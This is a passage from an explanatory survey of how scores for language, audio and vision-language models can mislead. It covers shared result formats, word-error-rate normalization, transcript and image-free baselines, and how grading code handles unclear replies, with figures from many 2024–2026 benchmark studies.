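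*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common file format for evaluation results. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the metric and whether higher or lower scores are better, and, if available, each answer. The team wrote converters for HELM, the EleutherAI harness and Inspect, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute. By May 2026 the project's collection of results covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources in 31 formats. The project started in February, the same month Hugging Face began collecting scores from its users. Contributors can send results from one collection to the other (EvalEval Coalition, *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*).

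The collection shows that evaluators usually record little about how they ran a model, and a converter cannot recover what they left out. Averaged over the 31 formats, only 23 percent of records include the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In 98 percent of all records, the service or software that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown.

When reports explain how a score was calculated, readers can avoid comparing results that share a name but were measured differently. Researchers who compress a model often check the damage with perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text (lower is better). It is e^(L/N), where L is the total prediction error and N is the length of the text. One popular script measures length in tokens, while the EleutherAI harness can measure it in words. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, the same predictions on the same text give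 a perplexity of 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words. A team that compared its compressed model's perplexity by words with a published figure by tokens would mistake the difference in units for damage from compression.

Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on fourteen of HELM's benchmarks and compared the scores item by item. They could not compare scores on one benchmark because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, which led the harness to pick different examples. On another, HELM's official records for a model called Pythia contained empty answers with a score of zero, while the rerun produced real answers that were mostly wrong. Some smaller differences remained unexplained. A common format makes such errors visible, but it does not always reveal their cause or show which score is right. The database keeps both of LLaMA-65B's MMLU results as valid records,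 each listed with its harness. The format works best for text-based tests of a single model, and so far it only partly supports multimodal tests and human preference ratings.

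## Audio models: from word error rate to broad test suites

Speech researchers have shared a formula for grading transcripts since the 1980s, but the formula does not settle when two spellings count as the same word. It is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I count the substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N the words in the reference. Scoring software lines up the two texts in whichever way needs the fewest corrections, then counts the corrections.

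Suppose the reference is "it is five o'clock" and a model writes "it's 5 o'clock". The software counts "it's" for "it" and "5" for "five" as substitutions and the missing "is" as a deletion. That makes three errors in four words, a word error rate of 75 percent, for a transcript any reader would accept.

Researchers therefore normalize both texts, or convert them to a standard form, before comparing them. A simple normalizer puts everything in lowercase and replaces punctuation with spaces. The texts become "it is five o clock" and "it s 5 o clock", with two errors in five words, or 40 percent. A normalizer that also expands contractions and writes numbers as digits makes the texts identical, so the error rate is zero. Both kinds are common. *OpenWER* (2026) compares the fairly conventional normalizer in JiWER, a popular scoring library, with the one OpenAI published for its Whisper speech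 recognizer, which changes much more. If two papers used different normalizers, a reader can't tell whether the model with the lower error rate made fewer mistakes or its normalizer removed more of them before scoring.

### What a normalizer can change

Few recordings contain as many numbers and contractions as that example, so the effect on a whole test set is smaller. It can still be large enough to change a ranking. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, ran Whisper on speeches from the European Parliament in its ordinary form and with a prompt that led it to write numbers as words. The reference transcripts also had numbers as words. These are the word error rates, in percent:

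| | Ordinary Whisper | Whisper with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| English, numbers not normalized | 8.46 | 8.38 |
| English, numbers normalized | 7.87 | 8.36 |
| Polish, numbers not normalized | 7.85 | 7.52 |
| Polish, numbers normalized | 6.97 | 7.23 |

Without number normalization, the prompt seems to make Whisper more accurate in both languages, but normalizing the numbers reveals that it makes Whisper slightly worse. A team that looked only at the unnormalized scores would have adopted the prompt for an improvement that was only in spelling. On speeches from the Polish parliament, which are full of dates and sums of money, number normalization alone lowered ordinary Whisper's error rate from 15.3 to 13.3 percent.

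Normalization also changes N, the number of words in the reference. The year 1984 is one word in digits, but under Whisper's basic normalizer it is three words when written out in English and six in French. Writing numbers out makes the reference longer, so each error elsewhere adds less to the word error rate.

Normalizers also introduce errors. Kacprzak and Fraś found that Whisper's English normalizer turns "It's twelve twenty-five" into "it is 1225" but "It's 12:25" into "it is 12 25". If the spelled-out version is the reference, a correct transcript that uses digits gets an error rate of 67 percent. The normalizer also merges "One hundred, two, one, one" into the single word "10211", while "100, 2, 1, 1" becomes four words. Scored against the one-word reference, those four words count as one substitution and three insertions, which is an error rate of 400 percent.

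Hugging Face's Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard deals with the problem by running every reference and every output through one normalizer, closely modeled on Whisper's. The normalizer removes punctuation, capitals and filler words and standardizes numbers and spelling (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Open ASR Leaderboard*). Developers submit scripts that run their models, and the leaderboard's team reruns them before publishing a score. By March 27, 2026, the leaderboard covered 86 systems and 12 datasets. Cohere Labs Transcribe had the lowest average error rate on short English recordings, 5.42 percent, followed by Zoom Scribe v1 with 5.47 and IBM's Granite Speech 4.0 1B with 5.52. Number normalization moved three of the four scores in the table above by about 0.3 to 0.9 points, far more than the differences between these models, which are meaningful only because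 all three were scored with the same normalizer.

Shared normalization works less well outside English. Whisper's code does only basic normalization for other languages, and Kacprzak and Fraś point out that the leaderboard has the same limitation. In March, Mistral's Voxtral Small led Cohere's model by 0.13 points on the leaderboard's multilingual track, which covered German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Differences in how the two models write numbers could account for a gap of that size. A shared normalizer also hides differences that matter to some users, such as a court reporter who needs every "um".

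Even with one metric and one normalizer, no model ranks first in every category. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 came seventh on short English recordings, but first in the multilingual track and on English recordings longer than 30 seconds, where Cohere's model came fifth. The leaderboard's success also gives developers a reason to tune their models to its public test sets. Hugging Face added 11 private datasets with several English accents in May 2026, according to its *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). These datasets are excluded from the default average, so they don't affect a model's official rank. The two firms that supplied them also sell speech data to developers, and a model trained on similar recordings might have an advantage.

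### From transcripts to questions about sound

Even a perfect transcript of an emergency call leaves out that the caller was crying and that a smoke alarm was ringing. Researchers had long used separate benchmarks for emotion, speaker identification and music. SUPERB, a suite from 2021, brought together ten speech tasks, each with its own metric. Its users keep a pretrained speech model fixed and train a small additional component for each task, so the scores show how useful the model's internal representation of speech is.

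Newer models can answer questions about a recording directly, and newer suites consist mostly of such questions. AIR-Bench, from 2024, has about 19,000 multiple-choice questions in 19 tasks and 2,000 open-ended ones, according to *AHELM* (2025), a later suite that includes parts of it. MMAU has 10,000 multiple-choice questions on speech, music and other sounds. MMAU-Pro, its harder successor, has 5,305 items, some of which require open-ended answers or test whether a model follows instructions. In *MMAU-Pro* (2026), Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues tested 22 models on it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 57.3 percent according to the abstract on the publisher's website and 59.2 percent according to the paper itself.

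Test suites have multiplied so quickly that researchers now build software to run them together. *UltraEval-Audio* (2026) covers 36 benchmarks and 24 models, and its additions include a spoken version of a Chinese text exam. Google Research's MSEB suite has eight tasks that test how well models represent sound, and Google Research reports much room for improvement on all of them. Developers of models that generate sound use another set of metrics, including an audio version of the Fréchet distance.

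Multiple-choice tests let audio researchers avoid the normalization problem, but models may be able to answer some questions without using the audio. The questions and answer options are text, and the models contain language models trained on enormous amounts of text.

### Transcripts against audio models

AHELM, the audio member of the HELM family, shows how well a system can perform using text alone. Researchers at Stanford, the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Hitachi America tested 14 audio-language models, which take in sound and text and produce text. Nine were versions of Google's Gemini, three came from OpenAI and two from Alibaba. The researchers measured ten aspects: audio perception, knowledge, reasoning, emotion detection, bias, fairness, multilinguality, robustness, toxicity and safety. They used 14 existing datasets and made two new ones.

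All models received the same prompts, without solved examples, and had one attempt per item. The temperature was 0, and answers could be at most 200 tokens. The researchers used up to 1,000 items from each test and ranked the models by mean win rate, as HELM does for language models.

The evaluation also included three baseline systems. In each, a speech recognizer (Whisper-1, GPT-4o Transcribe or GPT-4o mini Transcribe) transcribes the speech in the recording, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answers the question using only that text. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and led five of the ten aspects. The baseline with GPT-4o mini Transcribe came 6th of 17, ahead of nine of the 14 audio-language models.

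These are some of the results behind that ranking, in percent correct except in the first row:

| Test | Best baseline | Best audio-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing noisy speech (word error rate, lower is better) | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Emotion in lines from the sitcom *Friends* (MELD) | 57.3 | 51.6 |
| Sarcasm in sitcom dialogue (MUStARD) | 57.5 | 66.1 |
| Laughs, coughs and other vocal sounds (VocalSound) | 62.2 | 90.4 |
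| Questions about music (AIR-Bench) | 38.3 | 74.3 |
| Inferences from long conversations (CoRe-Bench) | 38.8 | 81.3 |

The first row shows a real weakness in the audio-language models of the time. The baselines ranked second, third and fifth on noisy speech, while the newer of OpenAI's two full-size GPT-4o Audio models had an error rate of 45.1 percent. OpenAI's dedicated speech recognizers had about a tenth of that rate. The baselines' high rank was a good guide for choosing a model for a product that mainly has to understand what people say in noisy places.

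In the second row, all three baselines beat every audio-language model on MELD, so the words of the script must reveal much of the emotion. On MUStARD, where the answer depends more on delivery and on who is talking to whom, the baselines ranked in the lower half. MELD alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a model recognizes tone of voice, because it mostly tests reading comprehension.

The three baselines took the last three places in the knowledge aspect, which consists of questions about music and other sounds. A speech recognizer has no words to write down for a violin solo, so GPT-4o has to guess from the question. The baselines' results on vocal sounds depended on whether the recognizer transcribed them. OpenAI's newer recognizers sometimes write "haha" for a laugh or "ahem" for a cleared throat, and the baselines that used them got about 62 percent. The baseline that used Whisper-1,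 which leaves such sounds out, got 28 percent.

A recognizer that labels speakers might close much of the gap in the last row of the table, so that row does not prove that long conversations require sound. The researchers generated CoRe-Bench from written scripts, and had a second language model check that each question was answerable from the script with the names hidden. But many questions concern "the first speaker", and the baselines' transcripts did not mark who was speaking. AHELM did not include a recognizer that does. Even with access to the recording, the two full-size GPT-4o Audio models scored only 34 and 36 percent.

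Not receiving the voice may even have helped the baselines on the new bias test, since a speaker's gender can't influence a system that gets only the words. One question is whether a person who says "I need to backspace that error" is more likely to be a programmer or a typist, and the correct answer is that it's unclear. The baselines scored about 86 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32 percent. But GPT-4o mini Audio, which does process the voice, also scored 86 percent, so the difference may have more to do with how OpenAI trains its models to answer such questions.

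Sixth place is therefore an average of very different results. It depends on how many of the tests use speech, and a suite with more music would have ranked the baselines lower. The win rates also depend on the opponents, which were mostly older and newer versions of Gemini.

Some of the grading in AHELM should be read with caution too. When asked for only a transcript, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio added a remark that the speech was in English, which raised its word error rate. On Thai speech, the best system had an error rate of 66 percent and the worst 727 percent. The researchers were surprised, because Thai shares vocabulary with Bengali, on which most of the models did better. A likely explanation is that Thai is written without spaces between words, so the error count depends on where the software divides the text. GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers on a five-point scale. It matched the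 human raters' mark exactly in only 50.8 percent of 197 cases, though it was within a point in 83.8 percent.

### How late broad testing reached audio

The HELM researchers tested language models in 2022, image generators in 2023, vision-language models in 2024 and audio-language models in 2025. The audio tests came three years after the language tests and used much the same method.

This is reasonable evidence of a lag but not of neglect, because the dates reflect one project's priorities and audio-language models became widely available later. The oldest ones in AHELM date from May 2024. The time between a model's release and its first broad test is a fairer measure of the delay, and for those oldest models it was about a year.

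The delay is clearer for fairness and safety. HELM's language version measured fairness, bias and toxicity from the start. AHELM searched earlier benchmark papers, technical reports and launch announcements for the audio-language models it studied, and found tests of abilities such as perception and multilinguality but none of fairness or safety, though the search may have missed some. A 2024 paper had already tried to get GPT-4o to answer harmful spoken requests, and AHELM reused its recordings. The test showed large differences between models. GPT-4o Audio refused at least 97 percent of the harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro 53 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite 25 percent.

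AHELM's fairness findings are less solid. AHELM singles out Gemini 2.5 Pro in its abstract for transcribing men and women unequally, with a p-value of 0.01, but the paper's tables give 0.02. Of the 51 such tests in the tables, two or three would fall below 0.05 by chance. Seven did, so some of the differences may be real. But the evidence against Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak, because it did better with women's voices on one dataset and with men's on another, though the second difference was not significant.

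AHELM was planned as a "living benchmark", with models added over time. HELM no longer takes new results, so newer audio models have to be compared on other suites.

### Answering without listening

AHELM's baselines had a transcript. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, removed even that. They ran eight models with only the text of each question, to get a blind baseline, a model's score without the audio. These are the average scores, in percent:

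| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 25.0 |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 25.0 |
| MMAU-Pro (multiple choice only) | 50.0 | 36.0 | 25.9 |

One MMAU question, about the source of "the moo sound", can be answered without the audio. Foo and colleagues divide models' scores without audio by their scores with it, and report that models keep 60 to 72 percent of their performance. This ratio overstates the problem, because guessing every answer on MMAU would earn 36 percent of the score models get with audio. If only the points above guessing count, models still keep a large share without audio: 45 percent on MMAU, 29 percent on MMAR and 42 percent on MMAU-Pro.

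The blind baselines also change how two models compare. Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3 beat DeSTA-2.5 on MMAU by 75.0 percent to 65.2. Without audio, Audio Flamingo 3 got 60.9 percent and DeSTA-2.5 got 28.1, so the recordings added 14 points to one score and 37 to the other. This doesn't prove that DeSTA-2.5 processes sound better, because Audio Flamingo 3 might also have been able to use the recordings to answer many of the questions it got right without them. But the language model Nvidia built Audio Flamingo 3 from scored only 45.5 percent on the questions alone. Training with audio made the model much better at answering these questions without audio, perhaps because the training questions were written in a similar way.

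Foo and colleagues also split the recordings into fragments and found that, of the questions models answered correctly only with audio, just 3 to 4 percent required the whole recording. The true share is probably higher, because they counted a question as answerable from a fragment if the model got it right with any one fragment. A model that guessed independently among four options for each of five fragments would be right at least once 76 percent of the time.

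Testing the same model with the question alone, with a transcript and with the recording separates the contribution of words from that of sound. *GlobeAudio* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports this comparison for Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash. The model scored 47.2 percent with the questions alone, about 63.4 percent with a transcript and about 72.1 percent with the recording. On this test, the transcript was enough for about 16 of the 25 points the recording added, and processing the sound directly added the other nine.

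Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives a formal definition of that gain:

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here A is the recording, T its transcript and Y the correct answer. I(A; Y) is the mutual information between recording and answer, which measures how much knowing the recording reduces uncertainty about the answer. If ΔI is close to zero, the transcript contains nearly everything useful, and a model that processes the sound directly should do no better than a cascade, which transcribes first and then answers.

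To test this, Billa compared three openly available speech models with cascades that paired Whisper with the same language model each one contains, so that a better language model would not be mistaken for better audio processing. Ultravox, one of the speech models, behaved almost exactly like its cascade. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96 percent of the time, and in most of those cases the transcript was correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash detected sarcasm better than the strongest cascade, by 68.1 percent to 60.0 percent, but the two were practically tied on emotion. Gemini also led by 2.0 points at judging whether film reviews were positive, but it trailed by 5.6 points when Billa added background chatter as loud as the speaker.

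Billa used text-to-speech software to make the recordings for the news and film tasks from written texts, so unsurprisingly a transcript was enough for them. The models are also old now. The study is a good reason to test for noise and to match the language models, but it cannot show how often real users need more than the words.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) tests emotion recognition more directly by varying whether the words and the voice convey the same feeling. For instance, a cheerful sentence spoken in a miserable voice would expose a model that relies on the words. According to Billa's summary, the paper shows that speech models rely on the transcript even when recognizing emotion.

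Including non-speech sounds does not guarantee that a benchmark tests listening, either. In *EXAM2* (2026), a version of Google's small Gemma 3n model that received text in place of the recording got 67.1 percent on questions about sounds. A version trained on the benchmark's own audio data got 59.3 percent, although it did better on speech and music. Either the text described the sounds well or the questions gave away some of the answers.

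Scores have risen a lot since AHELM. On *RAIL* (2026), published in June, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 85.3 percent and Gemini 3.0 Flash 84.7, compared with 66.8 for people and 65.7 for MERaLiON 2, the best open model. Different models, most of them specialized, lead in transcription. A low word error rate is a poor guide to how well a model interprets anything besides words. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, for example, came ninth among 86 systems on short English recordings in the Open ASR Leaderboard, well ahead of Whisper, but seventh of the eight models that Foo and colleagues ran on MMAU.

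### Whether to build a native audio model

A company that wants a voice product can connect a speech recognizer to a language model, or it can train a native audio model, which processes the sound directly. A native model requires large amounts of audio data and computing power, and the reason to train one is that it can use information a transcript leaves out. If the company measures progress with questions that can be answered without the sound, it may pay for audio training that improves how the model handles text rather than sound.

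Among the language models inside the eight systems that Foo and colleagues tested, one from Alibaba scored 50.8 percent on MMAU from the questions alone, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 28.4 percent. A team that switched from a weaker to a stronger language model while also improving its audio component could therefore see a large gain and wrongly credit the audio component. A team building software to recognize music or failing machinery could make the opposite mistake. It could see a transcript baseline in sixth place and conclude that native audio isn't worth the expense, although the same baseline ranked near the bottom on music.

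None of these studies documents a company that made either mistake, so the risk of misdirected investment is only inferred from the scores. Checking for it is inexpensive compared with training a model. A team can run its test with the recording, with a transcript and with neither, using the same language model each time. If the score with the recording is barely higher than the score with the transcript, the team needs either a different test or a cheaper product.

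## Vision-language models: what the grading code and the missing image reveal

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers usually test one with multiple-choice questions about pictures and treat the percentage of correct answers as a measure of how well it sees. But that percentage can also rise because the grading code gives credit for replies that contain no answer, or because the model works out the answer from the question alone, as audio models often do.

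### Grading a reply that contains no answer

Suppose a model is asked whether an industrial part is defective, with the options "Yes" and "No", and it replies, "The object is a nail." *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) found that the grading code of MMAD, a factory-inspection benchmark, converts this reply to "Yes" and marks it correct.

Grading code for multiple-choice questions usually looks for an option letter in the reply and has a fallback rule for when it finds none. Published benchmarks have very different fallbacks:

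- **Closest-option matching** picks the option whose spelling is most similar to the reply. MMAD uses a standard Python function that computes 2M/T, where M is the number of characters that match in order and T is the total number of characters in both texts. The nail reply shares an "e" and an "s" with "Yes" but only an "o" with "No", so "Yes" wins by 0.17 to 0.09. MMAD sets no minimum similarity, so any reply at all becomes an answer.
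- **Random choice** draws one of the options by lot. The original code for MMMU and ScienceQA, two collections of exam questions with pictures, does this. The nail reply would have an even chance of being right.
- **A default answer** is the same for every unclear reply. In POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, it is "yes".
- **Abstention** gives unclear replies no credit. MathVision, a mathematics benchmark, uses this rule.

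Likelihood scoring, which the Berkeley code used for MMLU, ignores the reply and takes the model's most probable option.

Hasan and Lwowski ran five open models on 1,670 yes-or-no questions from MMAD and scored the same saved replies under different rules. Pixtral-12B got 65.6 percent when unclear replies were matched to the closest option and 44.4 percent when they were counted as abstentions. Llama-3.2-11B got 74.1 and 52.2 percent. Random guessing would get about 50 percent, so the scoring rule determined whether Pixtral was well above chance or below it. Both models often described the picture instead of choosing an option, and Pixtral gave no clear letter on 29 percent of the questions and Llama on 37 percent. When they were allowed to write four times as much, the gaps between the two rules were still 17 to 18 points. The other three models, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B,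 gave clear letters, and their scores did not change.

To find out what Pixtral and Llama had answered, two people read a sample of 130 replies without seeing the correct answers or the verdicts of the rules. They agreed on 38 of the 40 replies that both of them read. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human label on 127 of the 130. The sample included 110 replies without a clear letter, and the model had committed to an option in only 23 percent of those. Closest-option matching gave credit for 72 percent of the 110. Abstention gave no credit for any of them, although in 17 percent the model had stated the correct answer in words, for instance "No."

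Likelihood scoring was no more reliable. On OmniMedVQA, a medical benchmark, Llama gave A the highest probability for 459 of 600 questions, although A was correct for only 29 percent of them. Llama scored 40.3 percent by likelihood and 56.5 percent by closest-option matching.

Closest-option matching can also lower scores. The code for PMC-VQA, another medical benchmark, applies it to every reply, even when it has already found a clear letter. On 153 of 600 questions, it replaced a correct answer from Llama with a wrong one. Overall, the matching lowered Llama's score by 19 points on PMC-VQA but raised it by 22 on MMAD, so no fixed correction would repair such scores.

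The best remedy in the audit came from MathVista, a benchmark of math problems with pictures. Its code has a language model extract the answer before matching, which would otherwise have added about 10 points to a score. With this step, the effect was 0.9 points.

### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Stronger models may always answer in the required format, in which case the fallback rule would never matter. The three unchanged scores on MMAD support this. Hasan and Lwowski tested only small models, compressed to fit on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory, because hospitals and factories that can't send images to an outside company have to use such models. They did not test large commercial models. They found no reliable change in the ranking of the five models when they changed only the fallback.

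Even a model that follows the format perfectly can get different scores from different versions of the grading code. The fallback never ran on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's MMAD replies, but the model writes out its reasoning before it answers and often repeats the list of options there, so a reply can contain several letters. Of the thirteen versions of the test program that come with MMAD, eleven keep the last matching letter and two keep the first. Qwen scored 78.4 percent with the last letter, which was always the answer it gave, and 68.9 percent with the first.

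How refusals are scored also affects the results of the strongest models. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra and microscope images, and counted refusals as wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 came 19th with 30.6 percent, far behind the older Claude Opus 5 with 44.4 percent. But Opus 5.5 had refused 500 of the questions. It got 55.5 percent on the other 616, while the overall leader, Gemini 4 Argon, got 54.9 percent on the full set. The 30.6 percent score is therefore a poor estimate of how well Opus 5.5 can interpret laboratory evidence. This doesn't make it the best model, since the questions it refused may have been harder, and a refusal is useless to a biologist who needs an answer.

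Limits on reply length can distort results in a similar way. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) allowed most models 128 tokens per reply. GPT-5.5 returned empty replies to 38 percent of the questions with images and 79 percent of those without, possibly because it had used up its tokens on reasoning. The paper excluded empty replies from its comparison. Marking them wrong would have greatly exaggerated how much GPT-5.5 depends on images.

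Using stronger models therefore removes one cause of error, rambling replies, but others remain. Hasan and Lwowski recommend that benchmarks report how often the fallback runs, publish scores under at least two rules, and state which part of a reply the code reads.

### Taking the image away

Even perfect grading doesn't show whether a model used the picture. The usual check is a blind baseline, in which the model answers without the image. Researchers have run such tests since the early days of image question answering, but they became more important with *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), a set of about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, drawn from exams, quizzes and textbooks. Its pictures include charts, diagrams and chemical structures, but many of its questions also test knowledge that a language model may have learned from text.

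Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, found that Google's Gemini Pro got 42.9 percent on MMMU without any images, compared with 22.1 percent for guessing. They proposed two measures:

multimodal gain = S_v − S_wv

multimodal leakage = max(0, S_wv − S_t)

S_v is the model's score with images, S_wv its score without them, and S_t the score of the language model it was built from, before any training with images. These are some of their results on MMMU, in percent, with gain and leakage in points:

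| Model | Original language model | Without images | With images | Gain | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx-X-MoE | 25.7 | 43.6 | 44.8 | 1.2 | 17.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 29.9 | 29.9 | 34.4 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4V | 41.2 | 45.1 | 53.6 | 8.5 | 3.9 |

Sphinx scored 10 points higher than LLaVA, but the images added only 1.2 points to Sphinx's score. A team that compared Sphinx with its original language model would have seen a 19-point improvement and might have attributed all of it to vision.

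The name "leakage" reflects a suspicion that test questions were in the training data. The measure can't establish that, because training on similar questions or learning to answer in the right format would have the same effect. Mixtral, the original language model behind Sphinx, scored 25.7 percent on MMMU without solved examples and 35.1 percent with two, which Chen and colleagues used to reduce refusals and standardize the answers. With 35.1 as the starting point, leakage falls from 17.9 to 8.5 points, so about half of it may have been due to format.

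According to *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), LLaVA did worse on text-only questions than Vicuna, the language model inside it. A missing image can apparently disrupt a model that was trained to expect one. When it does, the gain from adding an image includes recovery from that disruption as well as information from the picture.

### Repairing the benchmarks

Chen and colleagues also built a benchmark, MMStar. They gave eight language models 22,401 questions from six benchmarks without the images, and kept the 11,607 that at most two models answered correctly. Experts then selected 1,500 that seemed to require the picture. On these, language models scored about as well as guessing, while GPT-4V with images got 57.1 percent.

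Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) revised their own test, MMMU, in a similar way to create *MMMU-Pro*. They had four language models attempt each question ten times without the image, and dropped any question that at least three of the models usually got right. They also raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and added a version in which the model gets a screenshot or photo of the whole question instead of text. The MMMU-Pro score is the average of the scores on the ten-option and screenshot versions. Models scored 16.8 to 26.9 points lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU.

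More of that drop came from adding answer options than from removing questions that models could answer without the image. GPT-4o scored 69.1 percent on MMMU, 64.7 on the filtered questions with the original options, 54.0 with the extra options and 49.7 on screenshots. The filter accounts for about four points and the extra options for almost 11. Extra options make guessing harder, but they don't require a model to use the image.

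Li and colleagues warn that new versions of benchmarks often change the incorrect answer choices, the form of input and the mix of tasks all at once, which makes a lower score hard to interpret. The grading code also changed between MMMU and MMMU-Pro. Hasan and Lwowski found that MMMU's code searches the whole reply for an answer, while MMMU-Pro's searches only the text after the last "Answer:", and that neither benchmark's paper mentions the difference.

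*MMEvalPro* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the old questions but adds two to each. One asks about something visible in the picture, and the other about the knowledge needed to solve the problem. If the original question asks for the size of an angle, for example, the model may also have to identify that angle in the figure. A set of three questions counts toward "genuine accuracy" only if the model answers all of them correctly.

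On the original MMMU questions in this benchmark, GPT-4o scored 54.9 percent with images and 46.1 percent without them. Its genuine accuracy, which requires answering three questions correctly, was 25.1 percent with images and 8.7 percent without. Images therefore added about nine points to the original score and 16 to genuine accuracy. Guesswork on the original questions can explain only part of the fall from 54.9 to 25.1 percent, because answering three questions correctly is harder than answering one, even for a model that interprets images well.

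Huang and colleagues also estimated that only 3 percent of the original MMMU questions don't need the image. GPT-4o's score without the images was far higher than guessing plus those few questions would explain. Reading the questions is evidently not enough for people to find all the ones a language model can answer without the image.

### What newer models score without images

MMMU is now close to saturation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists 88.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as the 88.6 percent scored by the best group of human experts. For MMMU-Pro, it lists 84.6 percent with tools.

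The filter behind MMMU-Pro has aged as well, because it removed only what the language models of 2024 could answer. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran newer models on its 1,730 questions with and without the images, apparently in the version with four options. The scores are in percent:

| Model | With images | Without images | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 36.4 |
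| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 18.4 |

All three models answered almost half of the questions correctly without seeing the images, which inflated their scores. But the model with the highest score also gained the most from the images, and the model with the lowest score gained the least, so the ordinary ranking on this test was still a fair guide to which model used the images best.

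Asadi and colleagues report that frontier models kept 70 to 80 percent of their scores across six benchmarks without the images. On MMMU-Pro, the three models kept 35 to 57 percent of their points above the guessing level, which are the only points counted in the audio tests.

Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of the 1,730. Three models guessing independently among four options would get at least one correct answer on 58 percent of the questions, so the filter would discard most of even a flawless benchmark. It also favors questions whose text tends to lead the models to a wrong answer. This may be why GPT-5.1, with images, scored only 15.4 percent on what remained of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, compared with about 20 percent for guessing. The models' order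 changed on two of the three filtered benchmarks, but the models that swapped places were only one or two points apart afterward, which is too little to mean much with about 400 to 500 questions.

A blind score also depends on what the model is told. When Asadi and colleagues left out the image without saying so, models often described one anyway, which the researchers call a mirage. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried. A benchmark designer who screens questions by asking a model to guess may therefore keep too many that can be answered without the image.

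Han and colleagues tested 28 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, with and without images. They had already removed or revised questions that seemed answerable from the text, but the models still averaged 21.0 percent without images, compared with 35.5 percent with them. For some models, the wording or format of the questions differed between the two runs. For six models with matching records, the images added 16.8 points, slightly more than the overall average of 14.5.

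The gap between the best and the worst model shrank from 38.6 points with images to 18.5 without, which suggests that a large part of the difference between models has little to do with vision. But refusals make the blind scores hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the missing image and gave no answer in 48 percent of cases, compared with an average of 9 percent for all models. These responses earned no credit, which lowered Astra's blind score and made its gain from images look larger.

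On some tests, models score poorly without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) introduces questions on which six open models fell to between 1 and 9 percent without the image. With the image, they had scored 40 to 69 percent on the easiest version of those questions. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a LLaVA model fell from 94 to 50 percent on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions because it answered "no" to everything without the image. With about half the image blacked out, it still scored 88 percent.

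Comparisons between models and people also depend on the test conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 960 questions from ten benchmarks and gave them, with the images, to people and to 20 models. It reduced each question to two options so that the scores could be pooled. Thirteen models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they wanted.

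### Better vision or better language?

A team can raise a vision-language model's benchmark score by improving the part that processes images, switching to a stronger language model, or training the whole system on more questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of the model LLaVA-OneVision with language models of three sizes. On MMMU, moving to a larger language model added more points than giving the model the images. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, a larger language model made almost no difference to the score without the video, and the gains came from vision. A team that relied on MMMU could credit better vision for a gain that came only from a larger language model.

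A low blind score doesn't rule out this mistake, because a model may learn patterns in a benchmark's questions and answers during training. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, for example, have the answer "2". To measure this effect, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had covered every question. Before this training, the model scored 25.5 percent on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 percent on MMStar, so the two benchmarks would have looked about equally safe in an ordinary blind test. After training, its score rose to 39.1 percent on VSI-Bench but only 29.5 percent on MMStar.

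Brown and colleagues also trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions generated from the same templates as VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1 percent, but its score without the video rose almost as much, by 18.8 points. They then removed the 54 percent of questions that were easiest to predict from answer statistics. On the rest, the same training added 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without it, so some of the improvement did depend on the video.

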